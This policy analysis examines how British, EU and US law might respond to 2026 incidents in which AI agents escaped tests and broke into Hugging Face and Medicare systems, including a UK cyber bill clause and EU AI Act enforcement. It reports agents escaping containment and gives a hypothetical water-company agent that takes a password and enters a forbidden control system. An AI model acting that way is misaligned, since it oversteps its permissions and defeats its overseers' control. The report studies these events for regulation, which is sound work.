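
### Answering to Parliament

AISI has not always been easy for Parliament to question. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI while gathering evidence on AI and the workforce. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had not confirmed the request until that week, almost two months later. AISI had then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and asked for an answer by 15 September (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

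AISI replied late, and it had spent part of the summer dealing with an incident in its own tests. But the committee needed the evidence to finish its inquiry. Officials normally give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers, which is presumably why Byrne sent Narayan a copy of the complaint.

If Parliament gave AISI a right of access to models, it could also require AISI to report each year which models it had requested, when each one arrived and whether it was the final version. AISI could publish most of that now if the developers agreed. MPs would then not have to rely on newspapers to find out that a company had withheld a model.

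## Why the UK has no AI law and what its cyber security bill would allow

AISI was supposed to have a basis in law by now, but ministers have never published the bill they promised. The nearest thing to that bill is a single clause about AI agents, which the House of Lords added in October 2026 to a bill on the cyber security of hospitals, power companies and water suppliers.

### A promise that kept moving

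British AI policy is still based on a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In it, Sunak's government set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It asked existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors and deliberately put none of this into statute. It expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, but never did. That duty would not have applied to developers.

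Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new Labour government's planned laws, made a weaker commitment. It said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and the accompanying list of bills included none on AI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said an AI bill would follow within a year. It would make the voluntary agreements binding and turn AISI into an independent body.

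The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. By June, Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, which meant waiting for the next session of Parliament. This second delay probably did more damage than the first. AI companies and the creative industries had been fighting for years over whether developers may train models on books, music and pictures without permission, and a few fairly simple duties on testing now had to wait until that dispute was settled. It was still unresolved in July 2026, when a minister told the Lords that the government's copyright proposals had won over neither the creative industry nor the technology industry, according to Westminster Brief. The new session had begun two months earlier without an AI bill.

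In the same exchange, a peer accused the government of a "wait and see" attitude and asked when regulation would come. The minister gave no date. She repeated the government's case for sector-by-sector rules and said a "regulation for growth Bill" was coming. The exchange took place on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems.

On 30 November Burnham gave a different reason for waiting. He wants international principles first and hopes to negotiate them during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The next general election is due by August 2029, so even if the talks succeed on time, ministers would have one or two parliamentary sessions to write a bill, consult on it and pass it. If the talks overrun by a year, Labour may well reach the election with its manifesto promise unkept.

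### The claim that superintelligence is already illegal

At the Labour conference in September, Narayan gave a quite different reason for not having a bill. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model based on the transformer architecture" (the design behind nearly all of today's language models). He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

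This has some merit. Training a model usually means copying a huge amount of text, and British law lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission only if the research is non-commercial. A company that scraped the web onto servers in Britain to train a commercial model would probably infringe many copyrights.

But lawyers have called the claim overstated. Copyright law restricts copying, regardless of the model's architecture or capability. A developer can buy licences, as several already do from publishers, use text that is out of copyright or generated by other models, or do the copying abroad. Google has teams working on Gemini in London despite the copyright restrictions.

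A developer could also start from a finished model. In November 2025 the High Court ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model trained abroad was not itself an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. Under that ruling, a British company could download a model from overseas and continue training it in the UK. Much of this later training rewards the model for completing tasks, which requires far less of other people's writing and is also the kind of training that produces agents good at hacking.

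Copyright would be an odd way to regulate AI safety, because it is mostly up to the owners of works to enforce it. A novelist who sues a developer wants payment or an end to the copying, and can settle for money and let the developer carry on. AISI has no standing to bring such a case, even if it thinks the model is very dangerous.

Narayan's point about infrastructure is a reasonable prediction for the next few years, but a shortage of data centres isn't a prohibition, and the government is trying to end the shortage. The minister who answered peers in July spoke proudly of investment in infrastructure, "AI growth zones" and Britain developing its own AI capability. The government had earlier tried to remove the other obstacle that Narayan described as a ban, by proposing to loosen copyright law for AI developers.

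The claim matters less because none of the agents that broke out in 2026 came from a model trained in Britain. A real ban on building superintelligence in Britain would have left its hospitals and water companies just as exposed to models built in California. Within three weeks, Narayan had shifted his emphasis. On 12 October he said in a Cabinet Office press release, "We will legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it was looking at how to strengthen a cyber security bill already before Parliament.

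### What the October clause does

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the 2018 NIS Regulations. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a minister told peers that these regulations apply to operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital companies. Each sector has a regulator. Operators must protect their computer systems and report serious incidents, and the regulator can inspect them, order changes and impose fines. The bill would extend the regulations to large data centres, companies that run other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers", which a regulator must designate one at a time.

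The bill was a convenient place to put a rule about AI because it had government time, had already been through the Commons, and had a system of regulators, inspections and fines in place. However, the rule had to fit a law about essential services.

Discussing the bill's aims on 12 October, Narayan said the government was considering how near misses "can be identified and reported", how to reduce AI risks that run across many organisations, and how to investigate incidents so that others could learn from them. Ministers tabled their clause a week later, and the Lords added it to the bill on 26 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again, and that regulations and an industry consultation will follow.

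It works in stages:

1. **Trigger.** The clause is about incidents in which people lose oversight or control of an AI agent. This is narrower than AI risk in general. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon would not fall under it, and nor would a biased recruitment tool.
2. **Definitions.** Ministers would settle important definitions later, in regulations.
3. **Regulated persons.** The duties would fall on people and companies whom the bill regulates, and whether that includes the developer of a model is in dispute.
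4. **Powers.** The regulations could allow officials to inspect companies and test their AI systems, and could make developers test their own models. A company that refused could face penalties.
5. **Approval.** Ministers would have to consult, and Parliament would have to vote on the regulations before they took effect.

The clause is therefore an enabling power, which lets ministers make detailed rules later but puts no duty on anyone until they do. A government that lost interest could legally leave it unused for years.

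The clause's usefulness will depend on its definitions. An agent that ignores an instruction for ten minutes has escaped control in some sense. So has one that a criminal has hijacked, though existing rules already cover that as ordinary hacking. Loss of oversight is even harder to define. If a company runs a thousand agents and nobody reviews what they do, it has arguably lost oversight of all of them, even if nothing has gone wrong. A definition that broad would require reports from nearly every large user of agents, more than regulators could read. But a definition that required actual damage would leave out the near misses that Narayan said he wanted to hear about.

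Ministers chose to regulate in stages partly because the whole bill works that way. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, Part 3 lets them bring further sectors under the rules, make regulations on the security of regulated services and issue a code of practice. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, which the Labour MP proposed for the same bill in June, had the same structure. Even if Parliament had accepted it, the emergency shutdown power it proposed would not have existed until ministers had made regulations.

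### Whether it reaches foreign developers

Smith reads the clause as giving ministers power over AI companies "located anywhere in the world". The government has presented it as protection for British hospitals and utilities. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a law can protect a water company by regulating the foreign firm that supplies it. But they suggest very different amounts of power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

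The bill could cover a developer based abroad if it belongs to one of the regulated groups. The 2018 regulations already require some foreign digital companies that serve British customers to nominate a representative in the UK.

An AI developer isn't obviously a digital service provider, a group that covers online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list to find out whether the government thought it already included language models and agents, according to the amendment published by UK Parliament. Their need to ask suggests that the bill is unclear. Google and Microsoft are regulated as cloud providers, but that duty covers the security of their cloud services and doesn't require them to control a model.

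Smith argues that an AI developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its model. This is the most plausible way to apply the bill to AI developers, but it has three limits.

First, the regulator has to designate the supplier. It can do so only where disruption is likely to have a significant effect on the economy or on "the day-to-day functioning of society", according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The government's examples are companies that provide diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to water companies. A water company can't treat water without chemicals, but if it lost an AI model that schedules repairs, it could probably schedule them by hand. Even a model that is easy to replace could do damage while it is connected, and a regulator would have to decide whether that makes its supplier critical.

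The supplier must also deal directly with the operator. In September Clement-Jones and Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative, tried to extend the test to anyone who supplies an operator "directly or through one or more intermediaries", according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Amendments*. Their note says this would let regulators deal with dependencies "beyond immediate contractual suppliers", which the existing text evidently did not. Many businesses get their AI from a software firm that has built its product on another company's model. Smith thinks the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, could also be a critical supplier, but that is doubtful under a test of direct supply, because a water company that downloads such a model may have no contract with the developer, and the developer may not know the company exists.

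The third limit matters most for the events of 2026. The agents that entered Medicare's portal and Hugging Face's systems were not working for either organisation, and OpenAI was not acting as a supplier to either. A test based on supply would miss a developer whose agent breaks into a British hospital from outside. The hospital would have duties as the victim, but the developer might have none unless it also sold something important to a regulated service.

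The clause can probably reach some foreign developers, but only through their British customers and after a regulator has designated them. Ministers might go further and use their power to add sectors to cover AI developers as a group. They would then have to argue that developing or supplying AI is an essential service, which becomes easier as more of the economy depends on AI. That would be a big step to take through regulations, and it would come much closer to the law that Labour promised in 2024.

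### An agent that escapes at a water company

Suppose a large water company in England hires a British software firm to build an agent that schedules repairs and recommends changes to pumping. The firm builds it on an American developer's model. One night the agent can't finish a task. It finds an engineer's password in a shared folder, gets into a control system it had been told to leave alone, and changes the water pressure across part of a city. Staff notice three hours later and switch the agent off, and no one loses their water supply.

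Today the water company might not have to tell its regulator about the incident, because the 2018 regulations require reports only of incidents that significantly affect the continuity of a service, and this one did not. If the Drinking Water Inspectorate heard about it anyway, it could demand information from the company, inspect its security and order improvements, but it could not demand anything from the American developer. AISI could ask the developer for the agent's records and for help reproducing the failure, but the developer could refuse. Prosecutors would also struggle, because under Britain's main law against hacking they would have to prove that a person knew the access was unauthorised. The government has no settled plan for such an incident, though Narayan said in October that it was taking "the first steps" towards one with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre.

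Once the bill passes and ministers bring its main parts into force, the company would also have to report incidents that could have had a significant effect. It would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. The pressure change would very likely count. The regulator could also consider designating the software firm as a critical supplier. If national security were at stake, a minister could direct the company to act, for example by disconnecting every copy of the agent. These duties and powers all come from parts of the bill other than the AI clause, and they would apply in the same way to faulty ordinary software.

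If ministers make regulations that use the clause's powers fully, the regulator could do much more. The water company could have to report the loss of control as such, even if the agent had done no more than read the password. Officials could inspect the company, examine the agent and test whether it does the same thing again. They could also require the software firm to run its own tests, and fine either company for refusing.

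Officials might still be unable to make the American developer do anything, because it sold its model to the software firm and not to the water company. If the software firm is large enough for the bill to regulate, the developer might be covered as a supplier to that firm. Otherwise officials would be testing the agent from the outside, much as AISI does now. They would see what it did, but not the training that taught it to look for passwords or the developer's records of similar behaviour elsewhere. They would want this missing information most, because the same model would probably be running in hundreds of other British companies by then.

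If the water company had bought the agent directly from the American developer, the regulator could designate the developer and demand those records, but could not easily force it to comply. A company with no staff or property in Britain can ignore a British inspector for a long time. The developer's main reason to cooperate would be to keep its British customers, which is a fairly good reason for a large developer.

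The Drinking Water Inspectorate would also need someone who could understand the records. In July, before the AI clause existed, a peer asked whether regulators had the skills and money for their new duties under the bill. The minister replied that they would be able to recover more of their costs through fees and that the National Cyber Security Centre would advise them. Fees can pay for specialists, but few people can investigate a misbehaving agent, and every regulator the bill covers would be trying to hire them. It would make more sense for AISI to do the testing for all the regulators, using their legal powers.

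Regulators could also learn from foreign incidents, though Telecompaper reports that the government has proposed letting them share information only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes countries. That would include the US and Australia but exclude Japan and South Korea.

### A week between tabling and vote

Smith's complaint that Parliament hardly examined the clause is largely justified. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs debated the bill's general principles in January 2026, went through the text in committee in February and passed the bill on 16 June. The committee received about 40 written submissions, including from Microsoft, National Grid and PauseAI UK. Peers held their second reading in July and their committee stage in early September. The Lords committees on the constitution and on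 delegated powers, which check whether bills give ministers too much power, both reported in July.

The government tabled the AI clause on 19 October, after all of this, and the Lords voted it into the bill on 26 October. Anyone with a better definition of an AI agent had a week to find a peer to propose it.

Ministers can fairly defend using the cyber bill by saying they were responding to events. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in late July, after MPs had finished with the bill, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only in September. A separate bill would have taken another year or more. But this doesn't explain why the clause came after the Lords committee stage, since peers were discussing whether the bill covered AI models at the beginning of September, six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

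The bill is not yet law. Peers added the clause after the Commons had passed the bill, so MPs must consider the Lords' changes before the bill can receive royal assent. They can amend or reject the clause, but governments usually allow only a few hours for a whole set of changes, and the current government has a majority in the Commons.

The consultation on the regulations may be the more important debate, because it will cover who must report, what counts as losing control and how far down a supply chain an inspector may go. Companies, campaigners and AISI will be able to comment on a draft. Parliament will have less influence than it would over a bill, because MPs and peers can approve or reject regulations but can't normally amend them. A member who thought the definition of an agent was too narrow would have to choose between voting for it and having no rule.

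## The EU AI Act's enforcement powers and their first use

The European Commission already has most of the powers that British ministers might create by regulation, and several that they have not proposed. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand records from frontier developers, test their models, order changes, take models off the European market and fine the developers. By early December it had used only the power to demand records, and lawyers disagreed about whether the law covers the incidents the Commission was asking about.

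The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and national authorities enforce much of that part. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and the Commission enforces it through its AI Office.

### Which models carry the heaviest duties

Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Companies have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models that are among the most capable and could cause harm that spreads widely through the economy or society.

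Because nobody can measure systemic risk directly, the Act presumes that a model poses it if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as its tested capabilities or number of users. According to the European Commission, the rules apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is located. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can happen while the model is still in training.

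*Article 55* of the Act gives these developers four further duties:

1. evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find out how it fails;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
4. protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

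Under the Act, developers decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. They do not need a licence, but the AI Office can challenge their decision afterwards.

### The code of practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts therefore wrote a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for those with systemic risk.

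The safety chapter resembles the promises companies made in Seoul, except that developers report to an authority, the AI Office. A developer writes a safety framework and gives it to the Office. For each model, it must consider at least four dangers: loss of control, cyber attack, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It estimates how likely and how severe each one is, compares the result with limits it set in advance, and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends the Office a report on the model by the time of release. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

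The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (such as a model copying itself out of the company), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. OpenAI took nearly twice as long as the longest of these deadlines to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

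As under the Seoul commitments, developers still set their own limits for acceptable risk. But the AI Office can ask why they chose those limits, and developers can't change the legal duty itself.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the code, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

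A developer that refuses to sign the code still has the same duties. *Article 55* requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta therefore has to design and defend its own method, and it should expect more questions. A signatory can mostly point to the code, and the Commission must take its commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. This benefit is modest, and Meta evidently thought it didn't justify signing.

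### What the EU postponed in July 2026

The EU did delay part of its AI Act, as headlines reported, but it was a different part. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on the 24th, nine days before the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply.

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police. The rules for these systems will now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Rules for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, are delayed by a year to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

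The Omnibus did not change the date when enforcement against general-purpose models starts. Under an older concession, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. Frontier developers replace their models so often that few important ones will still benefit.

The EU went ahead with its rules about possible catastrophes and delayed the ones that would help a person whom a recruitment tool had wrongly rejected, which is close to what civil-liberties groups in Britain fear. One exception is that from 2 December 2026 the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

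National governments were unprepared. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, cites a European Parliament briefing which found that by March only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact for the Act, though the deadline had been the previous August. Enforcement against frontier developers does not have this problem because it needs one office in Brussels rather than 27 sets of national authorities.

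### From a letter to a fine

The AI Office would normally start by requesting information. Under Article 91, the Commission may require a developer to hand over the documents the Act obliges it to keep and any other information needed to judge whether it is complying. The office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making the request. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer.

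If the answers are not enough, the office can test the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting the board on which the member states sit. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, even if it has no complaint about the paperwork. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access it can demand:

- the model's source code and its weights;
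- the computers that host it;
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs;
- everything that the company's own employees can reach.

The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers did. Otherwise, the developer could learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them. AISI has none of these rights in Britain. The Commission may hire outside experts to do the work, but must consider whether they have had ties with the developer over at least the previous year.

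Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documents, copyright and the appointment of a European representative, but not with Article 55, which contains the safety duties. It can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model without meeting that condition, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate. On paper, the Commission could therefore take a model off the market with less preparation than it would need to demand one particular safeguard. A court would probably expect the evaluation anyway, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

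Withdrawal from the European market is a severe sanction for a product, but it would not have stopped the agents of 2026, because OpenAI could still run its models in California. An order to reduce risk suits that case better, because it could in principle cover how the company contains them.

A company can also offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and then close the matter. Many EU competition cases end this way. A binding commitment to run hacking tests without any route to the internet might do more good than a fine, and would come sooner.

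Under *Article 101*, the last step is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The developer can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

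In an emergency the Commission doesn't have to go through all these steps. If there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that a developer has broken the Act, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

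### Who would do the work

The AI Office had 140 staff in spring 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A member of the European Parliament had asked for the figure after the news about Claude Mythos, to find out whether the EU had the technical ability to enforce its rules. AISI, which has no enforcement powers, has more than twice as many technical specialists as the AI Office had safety staff.

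Forty people can read the answers to a few dozen letters, but it would be much harder for them to examine agents' transcripts as Wijk and colleagues did, for several companies at once, while also testing each new model. The office can draw on outside experts and on the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic has offered access to Mythos. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. Even so, the office and AISI would each achieve more with both the EU's powers and AISI's staff.

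The office also has a Scientific Panel of independent experts, which can issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert gives the office a reason to evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. On 9 October, the panel met Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. The experts warned that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security, that many incidents might go unreported, and that more capable models tended to drift further from their design objectives. Published accounts of the meeting describe these warnings as concerns, not as a formal alert.

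The office depends on developers for its information, so it also needs other ways to learn about problems. In August it opened a channel for public complaints, another for businesses that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could prove the most valuable, since OpenAI employees have already talked to Reuters about the hijacked German wiki site.

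### The first requests

The office sent its first formal letters on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". He describes the supervision until then as "very cooperative". In EU competition law, a company that receives a simple request can be punished for a misleading answer but not for failing to reply. The Commission seems to be following a similar practice with AI developers. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and can fine the company if that fails too.

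The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Most had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered the office's informal questions, Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they stopped people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored models after release.

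Virkkunen wouldn't name the recipients, but she said the Commission had left out some developers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. That gives companies a reason to cooperate before anyone compels them, and is a small sign that the powers affected behaviour before the Commission used them.

OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to other outlets' summaries of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This is the clearest case so far of what the legal power adds, because the Commission can decide for itself that it has not seen enough, whereas OpenAI set the terms when it let METR's investigators in.

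On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one subject was whether developers run models in environments they can't break out of (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 14 October, in Dublin, she announced that the office had "started enforcing these rules". She named no company there, and the subjects she listed match those of the August letters, so she may have been describing those letters. Bloomberg's sources, however, describe October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

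Both companies have replied. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Opening proceedings would formally start a case that could end in a fine, and would publicly commit the Commission to the view that the Act applies. It would not mean that either company had broken the law. The Commission can already use its investigative powers, including the power to test a model, without opening proceedings.

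### Whether the Act covers testing

OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that the Act does not apply, because Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 2(6) entirely excludes models built and used solely for scientific research. Legislators wanted to spare universities and start-ups from complying with product rules before they had a product.

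Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He said that legislators had never envisaged agents escaping during tests and that it was a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)). Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, similarly reads the duty to report serious incidents as covering models already on the market, so there was no clear channel through which OpenAI had to tell the AI Office about an unreleased one. He considers this a structural gap because the most demanding tests always come before release. Aviation handles this better because its accident investigators also cover test flights.

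The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act uses to mean a deliberate trial of an AI system outside the laboratory to collect data about how it performs. An agent did reach the real internet, but Anthropic thought its models were in a simulation, so it would be hard to call this a deliberate trial in real-world conditions.

The Commission's side has used two main arguments, which don't cover the same cases. The first came from an official who told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in Europe. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

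The comparison makes sense as policy, but the wording of Article 2(8) does not support it well. The exclusion ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, both of which are deliberate acts, and the wording does not mention a model's effects. A country that wants to punish a laboratory for a leak usually has biosafety rules that apply inside the laboratory, and Scannell's point is that equivalent rules are missing for AI.

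People familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg the second argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is more promising because Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little purpose if the Act never covered that stage. The recitals, which courts use to interpret EU laws, also call for precautions along a model's "entire" lifecycle.

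A duty under Article 55 still applies only to a model that is on the market. The Commission could find one in at least three ways.

OpenAI said that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face. DIGITAL SME, the trade body for small technology firms, points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product available in Europe and that its provider has duties under the Act. If that model was already on sale when the attack happened, the exclusion for testing before release would not cover it, and lawyers who treat the incident as purely a matter of unreleased models would be wrong about one of the two models.

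The unreleased model may not count as a separate model. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer does after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI trained its research model further from the same starting point as a product it was selling in Europe, the Commission could say that the research model was already on the market. Only OpenAI knows the history of its models in enough detail to settle this, which gives the Commission a good reason to request information.

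Internal use is a third way for a model to count as placed on the market. This can happen when a company builds the model into a system that it puts into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it is not available for models with systemic risk. A developer that has thousands of agents doing its everyday work is arguably using them, not testing them. However, the system must be put into service in the EU. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, suggests that the Act could still apply if a company's staff in Europe use what an internal system abroad produces. This would cover many large developers, though an agent attacking Hugging Face during a hacking test is a quite different case.

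The Commission's argument about escape and effects would not cover the Medicare breach, because no European organisation was harmed. Its other main argument, about risk assessment, could cover the breach if the model counts as being on the EU market, because a developer that failed to foresee such a breach in Australia also failed to foresee one in Europe.

OpenAI's conduct leaves it unclear whether the company thought the Act applied. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. But Euractiv's article links to its own earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both could be true if the notification came after the post. If OpenAI did notify the EU, it either thought the Act applied or reported the incident as a precaution, which would not mean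 it accepted that it had to.

The Commission should have expected this, since lawyers were already arguing in April 2025 about whether the duties apply during development, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) records. The Commission's guidelines set out how it will interpret the Act when enforcing it, but its *General FAQ* acknowledges that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, in the code or in guidance, how developers should report incidents that happen before release. That would help with companies willing to follow the clarification, but others could still take the question to court, and only amending the Act would be certain to settle it.

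The Commission probably has a case against OpenAI, but a narrower one than its public statements suggest. The case would concern what the company failed to assess and prevent in a model that was legally already on sale. Scannell's reading looks right for a research model with no connection to any product.

### How long the first fine might take

Two earlier EU laws gave authorities large new powers over mostly American technology companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply on 25 May 2018, and campaigners filed complaints against Google within days. The French data protection authority fined Google €50 million on 21 January 2019. It could act quickly because Google's Irish office did not yet take the relevant decisions, so it didn't have to hand the case over to the Irish authority.

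Most of the big cases went to Ireland, where the companies have their European headquarters, and moved much more slowly. The Irish authority first fined a large technology company in December 2020, when it ordered Twitter to pay €450,000. Its first large penalty, €225 million against WhatsApp, came in September 2021, more than three years after the law took effect. The record fine of €1.2 billion against Meta came after five years.

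The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is the better guide because the Commission enforces it directly against the largest platforms, just as it enforces the AI Act against frontier developers. The duties began for those platforms in late August 2023. The Commission sent X a request for information that October, opened formal proceedings in December and published preliminary findings in July 2024. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, 27 months after the duties began and almost two years after the proceedings opened.

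The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic have so far moved at nearly the same pace as the one into X, with about two months between the request and the expected opening of proceedings. At that pace, the first fine would come around the end of 2028, by which time the companies will have replaced the models involved several times.

The Commission has gained experience since 2023, and its procedural rules for the AI Act were ready before its powers began. It also still applies an older law, the Digital Services Act, to AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X under that law after manipulated sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, appeared on the platform. But the Digital Services Act had no dispute about scope as basic as the one over testing under the AI Act. Investigating why an agent broke into a server will also raise more technical questions than investigating how X labels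 its accounts did.

The fine against X also concerned the simpler parts of the case: misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers seeking data. The harder questions, about illegal content and disinformation, remained open. Even so, the US government reacted angrily and within three weeks barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the law, from entering the country.

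The AI Act may well follow the same pattern. The Commission can easily prove that a company never published a summary of its training data or didn't answer a letter, and neither case depends on what counts as testing. The first penalty under the Act could therefore have nothing to do with an escaped agent. Interim measures and binding commitments are the Commission's best means of acting faster on safety, because it can use them without waiting for a fine.

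## State laws, federal powers and lawsuits in the United States

Congress has not passed anything like the EU's AI Act. Three states have written their own laws for frontier developers, and California has also sued OpenAI under laws much older than AI. American authorities have a big advantage over British and European ones because most leading developers keep their headquarters, senior staff and records in the US, many of them around San Francisco. An American court can therefore enforce an order against them without another country's help.

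### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 came first, and the other two laws borrow heavily from it. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, these are companies that have trained or begun training a frontier model and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company has to write a safety framework, publish it and put it into practice, as the official digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53* explains. The three laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in who checks compliance:

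- **California's SB 53** has been in force since 1 January 2026. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, but only 24 hours to warn an authority if lives are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.
- **New York's RAISE Act** starts on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run it, and the state attorney general can also enforce parts of it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.
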